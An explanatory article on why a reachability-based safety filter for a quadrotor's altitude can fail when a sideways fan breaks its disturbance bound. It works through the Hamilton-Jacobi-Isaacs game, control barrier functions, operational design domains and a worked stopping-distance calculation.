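# Why a robot's safety guarantee fails when its model is wrong: the case of a quadrotor in a sideways wind

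## The quadrotor, its controller and the meaning of a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee in robotics is a proof that a robot will never enter a failure state, such as a collision, provided that certain assumptions hold. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes flights of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, whose controller had such a guarantee. During one flight, the researchers switched on a fan that blew at the quadrotor from the side, and it struck the ground repeatedly. In another version of the test, the quadrotor also compared its measurements with the model behind the guarantee, and it stayed clear of the ground.

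According to the researchers, the fan produced a force that the assumptions did not include. Understanding this explanation requires knowing how a quadrotor stays in the air and how much a proof about a robot covers.

### How a quadrotor flies

All four rotors push in the same direction, along the body's bottom-to-top axis, and each rotor's thrust grows with the square of its speed. *Development, Implementation, and Experimental Outdoor Evaluation of Quadcopter Controllers* (2021) gives the total thrust as the sum of the four rotor thrusts. The torque that rolls the body to one side is proportional to the difference in thrust between the left and right pairs of rotors, and the torque that pitches it forwards or backwards is proportional to the difference between the front and rear pairs. Each rotor also twists the body against its own direction of spin. Two rotors spin one way and two the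 other, so these twists cancel in steady flight. The vehicle turns its nose left or right when the pair spinning one way speeds up and the other pair slows down.

A quadrotor can move along three axes and rotate about three, but it has only four motors to control these six motions. *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks* (2024) classes it as underactuated for this reason. None of its rotors pushes sideways, so the quadrotor has to tilt to travel sideways or to hold its place against a push from the side. Tilting points part of its thrust sideways, and that part no longer holds the vehicle up.

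Thrust is also limited. A motor has a top speed, and an ordinary quadrotor's propeller cannot push downwards, so each rotor's thrust lies between zero and some maximum. A vehicle's control authority is the force or acceleration that its motors can still supply, and it needs this for both lift and balance. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) includes a simulated vehicle whose maximum thrust drops from 2.60 times its weight to about 1.10 times. To balance, the vehicle produces torque by giving one side more thrust than the other. Under the higher limit, the two rotors on one side can carry the whole weight while the other two idle, so the difference between the sides can equal the weight. Under the lower limit, each side can supply at most 0.55 of the weight. The other side must then supply 0.45 to keep the vehicle up,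 so the difference can be at most a tenth of the weight. Slowing the weaker side further produces more torque, but total thrust then falls below the vehicle's weight and it sinks.

Flight software has to turn a requested thrust and requested torques into motor commands. PX4's *Control Allocation (Mixing)* documents this step for one widely used autopilot. When the request exceeds what the motors can deliver, part of it must go unmet. *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020) describes a scheme that drops the lowest-priority demands first, starting with yaw (the turning of the nose) and protecting tilt the longest. In one of its examples, the software only had to give up yaw, but in another it also had to cut the total thrust before the vehicle could produce the tilt it needed.

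### The altitude of one vehicle

Fisac and colleagues applied their guarantee only to vertical motion. A separate on-board controller kept the vehicle steady sideways, and they assumed in their proof that sideways motion and height could not affect each other.

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. Here there are two, altitude and vertical speed. The command, written u, is a single number between 0 and 1 that sets the thrust of the motors, with 1 for full thrust. The model is the equation that predicts how the vehicle will move:

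vertical acceleration = k_T·u + k_0 − 9.8 + d  (in m/s²)

The 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity. The constants k_T and k_0 describe how the vehicle responds to the command. The researchers found them by putting the vehicle on a scale and recording how much the reading dropped at different values of u.

The last term, d, is the disturbance, the part of the real motion that the known terms leave out. If the known terms predict a steady hover but the vehicle accelerates downwards at 0.5 m/s², the disturbance at that moment is −0.5 m/s², whether the cause is a weak battery or a draught. The equation does not contain tilt angle or wind speed, so d must include any effect of a sideways wind on the vehicle's height.

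If d could take any value, no proof would be possible, because a strong enough downward push would overpower any motor. The researchers therefore assumed a disturbance bound, a range within which d stays. For the fan test they chose −2 to +2 m/s², about a fifth of gravitational acceleration in either direction, which they considered ample to cover the model's errors in vertical flight.

The constraint set contains every state that is not a failure, which in this room meant every altitude between the floor at 0 m and the ceiling at 2.8 m. The safe set is the smaller set of states from which some control can avoid failure forever, whatever the disturbance does within its bound. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, illustrates the difference with a car approaching a yellow traffic light. At some combinations of speed and distance, the driver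 can no longer stop or get through in time, so a violation is inevitable even though it has not happened yet. The same can be true of a falling quadrotor. If full thrust reduces its speed by 5 m/s every second, a quadrotor falling at 4 m/s needs 1.6 m to stop. At an altitude of 1 m it is still in the constraint set, but it is outside the safe set because it will hit the floor even at full thrust.

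### Safety filters and why researchers built them

A safety filter lets another controller act freely and overrides or alters its commands when safety requires it. The filter of Fisac and colleagues passes every command through while the state is in the interior of the safe set. At the edge, it imposes the command that best restores the margin from failure under the worst disturbance the bound allows. Close to the floor, that command is usually full thrust.

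The purpose was to let controllers learn on real machines. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its commands by trial and error. Gillula and Tomlin (2012) noted in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online* that researchers had seldom used it directly on hardware, because misleading training data could cause a robot to take a catastrophic action. Fisac and colleagues mention the makeshift protection used by those who did try it: a pilot ready to take over a helicopter by remote control, an empty test track for a car that practised power slides, and a safety net around an aerobatic quadrotor. Gillula and Tomlin instead placed the learning controller inside a second controller based on reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach or avoid under given commands and disturbances. Their quadrotor learned to control its altitude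 in flight, and the learned controller outperformed the one they had tuned by hand.

The filter can protect the vehicle from a very bad controller. In one flight, Fisac and colleagues set all the parameters of the learning controller to zero and started it in mid-air, so it first let the vehicle drop. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor stopped a small distance above the floor. The two controllers alternated there until, after about 40 seconds, the learning controller climbed away. By 60 seconds it was roughly following a path that switched between 1.5 m and 0.1 m, and the quadrotor never crashed during the flight.

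A wide disturbance bound gives a small safe set, so the filter often interrupts the learning controller. Gillula and Tomlin wanted to reduce these interruptions by estimating the disturbance from flight data. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) continued that work. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer a narrow bound, but a real force can exceed a narrow bound more easily.

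### The conditional form of the guarantee

Every safety guarantee has the form "if the assumptions hold, then no failure occurs." Akametalu and colleagues guarantee that the vehicle remains inside the constraint set if the disturbance stays within its bound throughout that set and the filter applies the safe command whenever the state reaches the edge of the safe set. For the altitude example, a full list of assumptions would also include that the vehicle starts inside the safe set, that the sensors measure altitude and speed correctly, and that the motors respond to u as the model predicts, apart from d. *Geometric Surface-Based Tracking Control of a Quadrotor UAV under Actuator Constraints* (2018) makes a similar point about a family of quadrotor stability proofs, which hold only while the motors can supply the effort that the controller commands.

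A safety guarantee is an if-then statement. It remains true when its assumptions fail, but we can no longer use it to predict whether the system will be safe. Suppose an engineer proves that a bridge will stand under any load up to ten tonnes. If the bridge collapses under twenty tonnes, the proof is still correct. The proof also gives no reason to expect a collapse under eleven.

So a crash under a controller that was proved safe can have different explanations, which call for different repairs. One is that the theorem is false and its proof contains an error, in which case someone has to correct the mathematics. The vehicle can then hit the floor even though the disturbance stays within ±2 m/s², the motors respond as modelled and the filter issues exactly the command that the theorem prescribes.

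A theorem describes an ideal filter, but the vehicle flies with a program that may have faults. Fisac and colleagues computed their safe set numerically on a grid, stored the results in look-up tables, and ran the filter on a laptop that communicated wirelessly with the vehicle. An error in reading the table or a lost message could cause a crash even if the theorem is true and the air is still. It is better to keep software faults separate from the theorem's assumptions, because a programmer can fix them without changing the model.

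The remaining possibility is that the theorem was true and the software worked, but an assumption was false. Fisac and colleagues present the fan test as a case of this, in which the vehicle met a disturbance that was not in the model and that it had not encountered before. The flight with the model check supports this explanation, because the check found a mismatch between the measurements and the model, which an error in the proof alone would not have caused. A fault between the laptop and the motors could in principle produce a similar mismatch, but the collisions came after the fan was turned on, so the air is a much more likely cause.

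An assumption can also be false from take-off. Akametalu and colleagues deliberately gave a filter a disturbance bound ten times smaller than the one in their previous experiment, so it assumed less disturbance than the vehicle experienced in normal flight. They asked the vehicle to follow a path that stayed inside the constraint set. Under the ordinary filter, without a model check, the quadrotor still left its computed safe set on several occasions and hit the ground twice in succession.

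### Leaving the operating envelope and leaving the safe set

The operating envelope is the set of outside conditions under which the proof's assumptions are true. In the altitude example, it is roughly all the air movements that keep d between −2 and +2 m/s². The safe set is a set of states, which here are combinations of altitude and speed. A vehicle leaves the operating envelope when the conditions around it change and leaves the safe set when its own altitude or speed changes, so it can leave either one without leaving the other.

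Suppose a quadrotor is hovering at 1.4 m, halfway between floor and ceiling, when a gust pushes it down at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The gust breaks the bound, but the vehicle gains only 0.3 m/s of downward speed and loses about 1.5 cm of height, so it has plenty of room to recover. An upward push of 3 m/s² just above the floor also breaks the bound, but it moves the vehicle away from the floor, the nearest danger. Fisac and colleagues prove more generally that the safe command still protects the vehicle when the bound fails in some parts of the safe set, as long as the bound holds everywhere along one contour of equal safety margin between the vehicle and failure.

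Suppose the air is still and the model is accurate, as the proof assumes, but the filter is off and a pilot dives at 4 m/s to an altitude of 1 m. By the figures above, the vehicle is then outside the safe set. With the filter working under the same conditions, any vehicle that starts inside the set is guaranteed to stay there.

Even then, the vehicle may not collide with anything, because the safe set allows for the worst disturbance within the bound and the real one may be milder. Fisac and colleagues saw a related effect in a flight during which the computer revised the safe set as data came in. The vehicle eventually left the original set, which was based on a cautious bound of ±1.5 m/s², without harm. It had stayed throughout within the final set, which the computer calculated from better knowledge of the disturbance.

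The two kinds of departure become dangerous in combination. When conditions leave the operating envelope, an ordinary filter keeps using the boundary its designers computed for the old conditions. That boundary may now be too close to the floor, so that by the time the filter commands full thrust, full thrust is no longer enough to prevent a crash. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* notes that safe sets computed in advance may no longer be valid under uncertainty, and that a robot relying on them can end up in danger.

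## What the proof establishes and what it assumes

The boundary at which the filter takes over comes from a game. Fisac and colleagues imagined an opponent who, at every moment, chooses a disturbance within the bound to push the quadrotor closer to failure. A state belongs to the safe set if the controller can keep the quadrotor from failing forever against this opponent. Such a controller can also handle any milder sequence of disturbances within the bound, so nobody has to predict the actual wind.

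### The game and its value

The game's score depends on ℓ(x), the signed distance between a state x and the nearest failure, which is negative for failure states. In the altitude example, ℓ(x) is the height above the floor or the gap below the ceiling, whichever is smaller. The score of a flight is the lowest value ℓ reaches during the flight. A negative score means that the vehicle left the constraint set, even if only for an instant.

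The controller tries to maximize the score, and the opponent tries to minimize it. The value function V(x) is the score that results from state x when both play as well as possible. Suppose that full thrust, even against the worst push within the bound, slows a falling quadrotor by 5 m/s every second. If the quadrotor is at an altitude of 1 m and falling at 2 m/s, it needs 0.4 m to stop. Its current distance from failure is ℓ = 1 m, but V = 0.6 m because that is the lowest height to which the opponent can force it. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more.

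The score replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the vehicle ever crashes with a number. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial on the method, describe this as turning a "game of kind" into a "game of degree", which standard numerical tools can solve. In their game, the opponent learns each command as the controller gives it and can respond at once, but cannot foresee later commands. Real wind does not react to the commands, but a guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for whatever the controller does.

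*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still defines the value of a state as the smallest margin that the controller can maintain at all times under the worst disturbance.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

Nobody can try out every possible flight, so the researchers calculate V from an equation. For a game that lasts from time 0 to time T, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation is:

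min { ℓ(x) − V(x,t),  ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d [ ∂V/∂x · f(x,u,d) ] } = 0,  with V(x,T) = ℓ(x)

The function f is the model, and it gives the rate at which the state changes. For the quadrotor, the rate of change of altitude is the vertical speed, and the rate of change of vertical speed is k_T·u + k_0 − 9.8 + d.

The product ∂V/∂x · f is the rate at which V changes because the vehicle moves. ∂V/∂x has two slopes, one for altitude and one for speed. In the example above, an extra metre of altitude adds a metre of margin. Extra upward speed adds margin at a rate of 0.4 m per m/s, because a slower fall needs less room to stop. The vehicle is losing 2 m of altitude per second, which removes 2 m of margin per second. Full thrust against the worst push adds 5 m/s of upward speed per second, which adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 m of margin per second. The two effects cancel, so V is not changing.

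In "max_u min_d", the controller chooses the command u to maximize this rate, and the opponent chooses the disturbance d to minimize it. When the floor is the nearer danger, upward speed is valuable, so the controller chooses u = 1 and the opponent chooses d = −2 m/s². When the ceiling is the nearer danger, the slope for speed is negative, so they choose u = 0 and d = +2 m/s². The best choice is always at one end of the range because the command and the disturbance each enter the model as a simple added term.

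The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes over time when the state is held fixed. As the end of the game approaches, less time remains for an accident, so V can rise even if the state stays the same. At time T no time remains, so the value equals the current distance from failure, V(x,T) = ℓ(x).

The difference ℓ − V measures how much closer to failure the vehicle will come than it is now. It cannot be negative, because the lowest distance over the whole flight cannot exceed the distance now. The outer "min { … } = 0" means that neither expression inside the braces is negative and at least one is zero. If ℓ − V is zero, the vehicle is already as close to failure as it will get under best play. If ℓ − V is positive, the closest approach is still ahead, and V stays constant under best play until the vehicle reaches it.

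A computer solves the equation backwards from time T on a grid of states. In each step, as described in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), the program takes the current estimate of V at each grid point and adds the max-min rate multiplied by a short time step. If the result is greater than ℓ, the program replaces it with ℓ. When further steps no longer change V, the answer holds for an unlimited future. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and according to Tonkens and colleagues this usually limits the method to fewer than six. A full description of a quadrotor's motion needs twelve: three each for position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided this difficulty by choosing examples with few variables, such as one with only altitude and vertical speed.

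The filter passes on the learning controller's command while V(x) > 0. Otherwise, it gives the safe command, the u that achieves the maximum in the equation.

At the edge, a gentler command would be enough in principle, as long as it kept V from falling. Fisac and colleagues preferred the command with the greatest predicted increase in V because it leaves a larger margin if the model is wrong.

### The argument and its premises

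The guarantee follows from five premises:

1. The vehicle starts in the safe set.
2. Its state changes continuously, as the model describes for some disturbance d, so it cannot leave the safe set without passing through a state where V = 0.
3. At every such state, some command keeps V from falling, whatever disturbance within the bound the opponent chooses.
4. The real disturbance at that state lies within the bound.
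5. The filter gives that command as soon as the vehicle reaches the edge, and the motors carry it out.

It follows that V never drops below zero. Since ℓ is never less than V, the altitude stays between 0 and 2.8 m forever.

Fisac and colleagues prove by contradiction that a suitable command exists at the edge. If no command could keep V from falling at some state in the safe set, the backward calculation would keep lowering V there and never settle. The other premises are not theorems but claims about a particular vehicle in a particular room, and someone has to check them there.

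**The proof assumes that the disturbance stays within its bound.** In the example, suppose the air pushes down by 1 m/s² more than the bound allows. Full thrust then slows the fall by only 4 m/s every second, which adds 1.6 m of margin per second, while the loss of altitude removes 2 m. V therefore decreases by 0.4 m every second, even though the filter is giving the right command.

**The disturbance depends only on the state.** Fisac and colleagues treat d as an unknown function of altitude and speed, written d(x). *From Space to Time* (2025) also starts with a disturbance field that assigns one value of d to each state. A fan turned on mid-flight violates this assumption, because the same altitude and speed then go with two different disturbances. The game still covers this case, because its opponent may vary d over time within the bound. The assumption matters more when researchers use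 measurements from earlier in a flight to set the bound for later. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another variable, so that recent measurements count for more than old ones.

**The proof assumes that the disturbance acts independently of the command.** The model adds the effect of d to the effect of u, and neither changes the other. A sideways wind can break this assumption. A quadrotor that tilts in the wind loses a fraction of its lift, so the loss in m/s² is greatest when the filter calls for full thrust. Fisac and colleagues say that they made the assumption to keep the explanation simple and that their results can be adapted to do without it. The worst-case argument would also hold if the bound were wide enough to contain the disturbance at every possible command.

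The theorem assumes that the controller can fully observe the altitude and speed. In the laboratory, a camera-based motion-capture system supplied both. If an altitude reading is 5 cm too high, the filter acts at least 5 cm too late. The bound on d does not cover this error, because d is an error in the predicted acceleration, whereas a wrong reading makes the filter look up V at the wrong position.

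The proof assumes that the motors deliver the command. A small loss of lift from a weak battery can count as part of the disturbance d, and the guarantee still holds while the total stays within the bound. But if a motor stops, or has to use its thrust to keep the vehicle level, the quadrotor may be unable to carry out the safe command.

**The filter acts in time.** The theorem assumes that the switch happens at the instant V reaches zero. A real program takes time to read the sensors, look up V and send a command. A vehicle falling at 2 m/s drops 10 cm during a delay of a twentieth of a second. Engineers can allow for this by switching slightly before V reaches zero, but they then have to assume a limit on the delay.

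### How a partly wrong model can still protect

Earlier work required the disturbance bound to be correct at every state, or at least everywhere in the constraint set. Fisac and colleagues proved that a much weaker condition is enough to guarantee safety.

V is like the height of a hill over a map whose axes are altitude and speed. Each contour joins the states with the same value of V. The contour V = 0 is the edge of the safe set, and the contours for higher values lie inside it. At every state in the safe set, the equation provides a command that keeps V from falling, so these commands can keep a vehicle inside any of the contours. The vehicle would have to cross the contour to get out, so the disturbance needs to be within its bound only there.

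This is their Corollary 2. For any number α of zero or more, if the real disturbance lies within the bound at every state where V(x) = α, then a vehicle that starts with V of at least α and follows the safe command will keep V at or above α forever. For a vehicle at state x, it is therefore enough that the bound is correct along one contour with α between 0 and V(x).

Suppose a draught along the floor breaks the bound at every altitude below 0.5 m and nowhere else. V is never greater than ℓ, so every state on the contour V = 0.6 m is at least 0.6 m above the floor and therefore above the draught. A vehicle hovering at 1 m has V = 1 m. If the filter gives the safe command before the vehicle crosses the 0.6 m contour, the vehicle never reaches the draught, however badly the model describes the air there.

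The ordinary filter does not use this protection, because it gives the safe command only when V reaches zero. Until then, the learning controller can fly through the 0.6 m contour, where the safe command would have held the vehicle, and down into the draught. The ordinary filter can therefore tolerate errors elsewhere, such as one that appears only in slow flight near the middle of the room, but an error along the zero contour can make it fail.

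A filter that acted earlier would need a specific contour at which to intervene. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the corollary doesn't determine which value of α to choose or whether any contour is correct at all, so they estimated confidence in the bound from flight data. The assumption that d depends only on the state also matters here, because a contour that is correct now may no longer be correct after someone moves a fan.

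### The same condition for control barrier functions

The switching rule has a practical drawback. It allows anything until the last moment and then demands full thrust, so the vehicle may alternate between the two controllers at the edge. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. Let h(x) be a function that is zero or more on some safe set and negative on every failure state. The condition is:

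max_u min_d [ ∂h/∂x · f(x,u,d) ] ≥ −γ·h(x)

The left side is the same max-min rate as in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, with h in place of V. The designer chooses the positive number γ on the right. At the edge, where h = 0, some command must keep h from falling. Further inside, h may fall, but no faster than a rate proportional to its current value.

In flight, the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the command closest to the requested one that still satisfies the limit. The problem includes a term for the worst disturbance, which the computer finds by checking the corners of the bound. For the quadrotor's altitude, these are −2 and +2 m/s². Tonkens and colleagues say the problem can be solved more than 100 times a second for typical robots.

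In the earlier example, the quadrotor is at 1 m and falling at 2 m/s, and V is 0.6 m. With h = V and γ = 1 per second, the smoother filter lets V decrease by at most 0.6 m/s. The descent alone reduces V by 2 m/s, so slowing the fall must offset at least 1.4 m/s of that. Each 1 m/s² of upward acceleration offsets 0.4 m/s, so the quadrotor must accelerate upward at 3.5 m/s² or more after the assumed worst push of −2 m/s². The switching rule would still have allowed free fall at this point, but both methods rely on that assumed worst push. If the real push is −4 m/s², the same thrust gives an upward acceleration of only 1.5 m/s², and V decreases by 1.4 m/s instead of the permitted 0.6 m/s.

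Finding a function h that satisfies the condition is the hard part, and solving the game is one way to do it. In *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) joined the two methods by defining a game whose value function can be used in a barrier condition. Their guarantee also holds only for bounded disturbances. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety with Agency* that an ordinary V, if continuously differentiable, is automatically a valid control barrier function for the largest possible safe set. Functions found in other ways usually protect a smaller set.

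A barrier function from another source may also lack the inner fences that Corollary 2 needs. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, early barrier conditions kept the vehicle from leaving any inner contour. Safety did not require this, so researchers relaxed it to the modern condition, which guarantees only that the vehicle can stay inside the outermost fence. Tonkens and colleagues similarly complain that all contours of the game's value function can serve as fences, an unnecessarily strong property that can lengthen the calculation. But the extra fences are useful when the model may be partly wrong.

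Some results describe what remains of the guarantee under a disturbance that the designer of h did not include. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the state stays within a relaxed version of the original set. This is useful if the designer has left some space between the edge of the original set and the floor; otherwise, the relaxed set can include states below the floor. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) instead includes the disturbance in the condition from the start, which protects the original set as long as the disturbance stays within the assumed bound.

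Recalculating the function during flight does not remove the dependence either. Tonkens and colleagues developed a method that does this, but they warn that it cannot guarantee safety when the disturbance suddenly grows. The vehicle may then be in a state that was safe under the old disturbance but is unsafe under the new one.

### Is a guarantee that excludes strong wind empty?

A sceptic might say that this proves very little, because strong wind is one of the main dangers to a small aircraft, and a guarantee that leaves it out seems to cover only the flights that didn't need it.

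No guarantee can cover every disturbance, though. If full thrust gives the vehicle 7 m/s² of upward acceleration in still air, a disturbance bound of ±8 m/s² produces an empty safe set, because the opponent can push the vehicle to the floor from anywhere. The guarantee is still useful within its limits. The untrained controller that let the quadrotor drop in mid-air would have crashed it even without wind, and the filter prevented this.

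The better answer to the sceptic is that people can check and enforce the conditions. Engineers call a declared list of such conditions an operational design domain. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) defines it as the conditions and behavioural assumptions under which people can expect a system to operate safely. For collision avoidance between aircraft, for example, the list includes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Oh and colleagues compare such a domain to a social contract between a robot's operator, the public and policymakers, because all of them can see when the robot has to be safe. The operator of a quadrotor could measure the wind before take-off, refuse to fly above a stated wind speed and land if the wind rises. After an accident, investigators also have a short list of assumptions to check.

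A declared condition supports the guarantee only if it keeps the disturbance within the bound the proof assumes. That bound is ±2 m/s² of vertical acceleration, but an operator on the ground measures wind speed, so someone has to work out which winds satisfy it. If they get this wrong, the vehicle can be inside its operational design domain (the declared conditions) but outside its operating envelope (the conditions under which the assumptions are true). *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) notes that recent events suggest systems may behave unexpectedly even inside their declared domains.

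The sceptic can also reply that nobody can list every condition that matters. Fisac and colleagues concede much of this when they write of "the impossibility of accounting for every aspect of the real system" in a model simple enough to use. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), experts have traditionally written operational design domains by hand, early in development. At that stage they have little experience of the finished machine in use. The paper proposes deriving the domain from data instead. This may reveal conditions that the experts overlooked, but data collected before anyone turned on a fan would contain little information about the fan. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* concludes that engineers must also assess how a system will behave outside its domain, because unpredicted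 events or failures may take it there.

Bajcsy and Fisac face a harder version of this problem when they extend safety filters to AI systems that interact with people, such as chatbots. In their version of the game, the person's behaviour replaces the wind, and a set of "allowable" human actions replaces the disturbance bound. Their theorem guarantees that the system will stay out of the states it recognises as failures, for every human action in that set, provided that the filter's monitor rates the starting state as safe. Designers can include every possible action, which makes the system very cautious, or exclude some, such as a person knowingly doing something harmful. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that learned models of people will allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. These are weaker than a strict if-then guarantee and can leave a system vulnerable to very rare events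 with severe consequences.

An incomplete list of causes matters less for the quadrotor in one respect, because the disturbance bound limits the total effect, whatever its causes. The designers need not have thought of every cause as long as the total stays within ±2 m/s². They do need a reason to believe that it will, and the errors they had allowed for were those of vertical flight. A sideways wind could affect the vertical motion only indirectly, through the tilt of the vehicle and the limited thrust of its motors.

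## How a sideways wind becomes a collision with the floor: a worked calculation

A filter can give the correct command and still let the vehicle hit the floor. The following calculation shows how. It uses the altitude model of Fisac and colleagues, which contains only altitude, vertical speed and one vertical disturbance. The numbers for the vehicle and the wind are illustrative, not taken from the flight test. At full thrust in still air, the vehicle accelerates upwards at 6 m/s². The designers assume that the disturbance never adds more than 2 m/s² of downward acceleration. The vehicle is descending at 2 m/s in a room 2.8 m high.

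### The stopping distance

Call the upward acceleration at full thrust A, the downward disturbance D and the speed of descent v. The net upward acceleration is A − D, so the vehicle takes a time of v/(A − D) to stop. Its speed falls steadily from v to zero, which makes its average speed v/2. Multiplying the time by the average speed gives:

stopping distance = v²/(2(A − D))

With the designers' numbers, this is 4/8 = 0.5 m. The filter commands full thrust only when the vehicle is 0.5 m above the floor. In still air, the vehicle would stop after 0.33 m, 0.17 m above the floor. With the full 2 m/s² disturbance, it would stop exactly at floor level.

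Suppose the true disturbance is 3 m/s². The vehicle slows by only 3 m/s every second and needs 0.67 m to stop. Over the 0.5 m it has, v² falls by 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, from 4 to 1, so it hits the floor at 1 m/s, a third of a second after the filter takes over. Full thrust is the best command against either disturbance, but the filter needed to give it 17 cm higher to avoid the collision.

A slower descent makes the impact gentler but does not prevent it. At 1 m/s, the filter takes over at 12.5 cm above the floor, but the vehicle needs 16.7 cm to stop, so it hits the floor at 0.5 m/s. With these accelerations, the vehicle always hits the floor at half the speed it had when the filter took over.

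### How a sideways push takes away lift

A fan blowing sideways can make a quadrotor hit the floor without pushing it down. Fisac and colleagues explain that the controllers for tilt and sideways position used extra control authority to steady the quadrotor in the airflow, which acted on its vertical motion as a force missing from the model. They do not say how much of that force came from tilting and how much from balancing, but we can roughly calculate both from the example.

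When the vehicle tilts by an angle θ, only a fraction cos θ of its thrust points upwards, so it loses a fraction 1 − cos θ of its lift. At full thrust, the rotors must cancel gravity and add 6 m/s², which makes 15.8 m/s² in total. A tilt of 10° removes 0.24 m/s² of this, 20° removes about 0.95 m/s², and 30° removes 2.1 m/s². At 30°, the tilt alone exceeds the designers' bound. A smaller tilt is enough if other errors have used part of the bound. If a weak battery removes 1 m/s², for instance, a tilt of 21° uses up the rest.

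The loss is smaller in a hover. A vehicle hovering at a tilt of 30° needs 11.3 m/s² of thrust and loses 1.5 m/s² of it, which is within the bound. It can therefore hover in the wind without violating the assumption, then violate it as soon as the filter commands full thrust.

Still, a steady wind has to be very strong to break the bound through tilt alone. A vehicle hovering at a 30° tilt is balancing a sideways push of 5.7 m/s², more than half its weight. At full thrust, it can balance the same push with a tilt of 21°, which reduces its upward acceleration by only about 1 m/s². The larger loss of 2.1 m/s² lasts only while the vehicle stays at 30°. But the whole braking manoeuvre takes about half a second, so a short delay in levelling, or a gust that makes the vehicle swing, can use up much of that time.

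Balancing can remove more lift. At full thrust no rotor can speed up, so the flight software can produce torque only by slowing some rotors down. If it reduces the thrust of the two rotors on one side by a fifth, total thrust falls by a tenth, or 1.6 m/s². With a tilt of 20° as well, the loss of lift is about 2.4 m/s². If balancing instead removes 14% of total thrust, the loss reaches the 3 m/s² that caused the collision above.

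Whether the vehicle gives up lift in this way depends on its software. *On executing aggressive quadrotor attitude tracking maneuvers under actuator constraints* (2018) cites a method that puts torque ahead of total thrust when the motors cannot supply both, and the scheme in *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* also protects tilt before thrust. This makes sense because a vehicle that tips over loses all its lift. The simulation in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* gives thrust no priority over torque. It calculates thrust from the actual rotor speeds rather than assuming that the vehicle receives what the controller requested. The altitude model does assume this, because u = 1 always means the full 15.8 m/s² of lift.

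### What wind and floor do to the rotors

The calculation so far leaves out how a crosswind and a nearby floor change each rotor's thrust. These changes sometimes help the vehicle.

In *Direct Rotor Thrust Sensing and Feedback Control for Disturbance Rejection of Multirotors*, Böhm, Brünig and colleagues (2026) measured the need for extra balancing. They mounted two rotors on a see-saw and blew air across one of them. Blades on different sides of a rotor meet the air at different speeds and angles, which can produce a torque that lifts the nose. The torque appeared at a wind speed of about 6 m/s and grew with the wind. An ordinary controller raised the thrust of the other rotor, overshot and drove the see-saw to its limit. The researchers had deliberately tuned this controller poorly to show the benefit of their own method, which measures thrust directly, so a good autopilot would probably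 swing less, though it would still have to counter the torque.

Crosswind can also increase thrust, an effect called translational lift. According to *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026), wind carries a rotor's wake away from beneath it. This weakens the downward flow through the rotor, so the blades meet the air at a steeper angle and produce more lift. *Aerodynamics of Rotor Blades for Quadrotors* (2016) gives a blade theory that accounts for part of the gain. The parts of the thrust that depend on blade pitch and blade shape grow by a fraction 1.5μ², where μ is the wind speed across the rotor divided by the blade tip speed. If the wind moves at a tenth of the tip speed, the increase is 1.5%, or roughly 0.24 m/s² at full thrust. This would recover a quarter of what the vehicle loses at a tilt of 20°, and the weaker downward flow would recover some more.

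When a quadrotor leans into the wind, some of the wind also blows down through its rotors. In the rotor equation of Böhm and colleagues, this extra downward flow reduces thrust. Upward flow should increase thrust, but when they tested a rotor with a fan directly below it, blowing at up to 9 m/s, thrust fell when the fan blew hardest. They attribute this to the vortex ring state, in which a rotor draws its own wake back in.

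A quadrotor usually gains lift near the floor, because the air its rotors push down cannot escape freely and the pressure beneath it rises. *Hoverflie* (2026) reports that this ground effect can reach up to five rotor radii above the ground for quadrotors. *Empirical Study of Ground Proximity Effects for Small-scale Electroaerodynamic Thrusters* (2023) summarises experiments by Conyers and colleagues in which a quadrotor arrangement of nine-inch rotors gained at most about 20% in thrust, at heights below about one rotor radius. In *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) fixed a quadrotor above a movable board and found that the thrust its rotors produced at a given speed changed by around 30%.

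Gains of this size would soften or prevent the collision in the example. If thrust rises by 20% over the last 11 cm, about one radius of a nine-inch rotor, the vehicle that faced 3 m/s² hits the floor at about 0.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s. With a 30% gain over the same distance, it would just stop in time.

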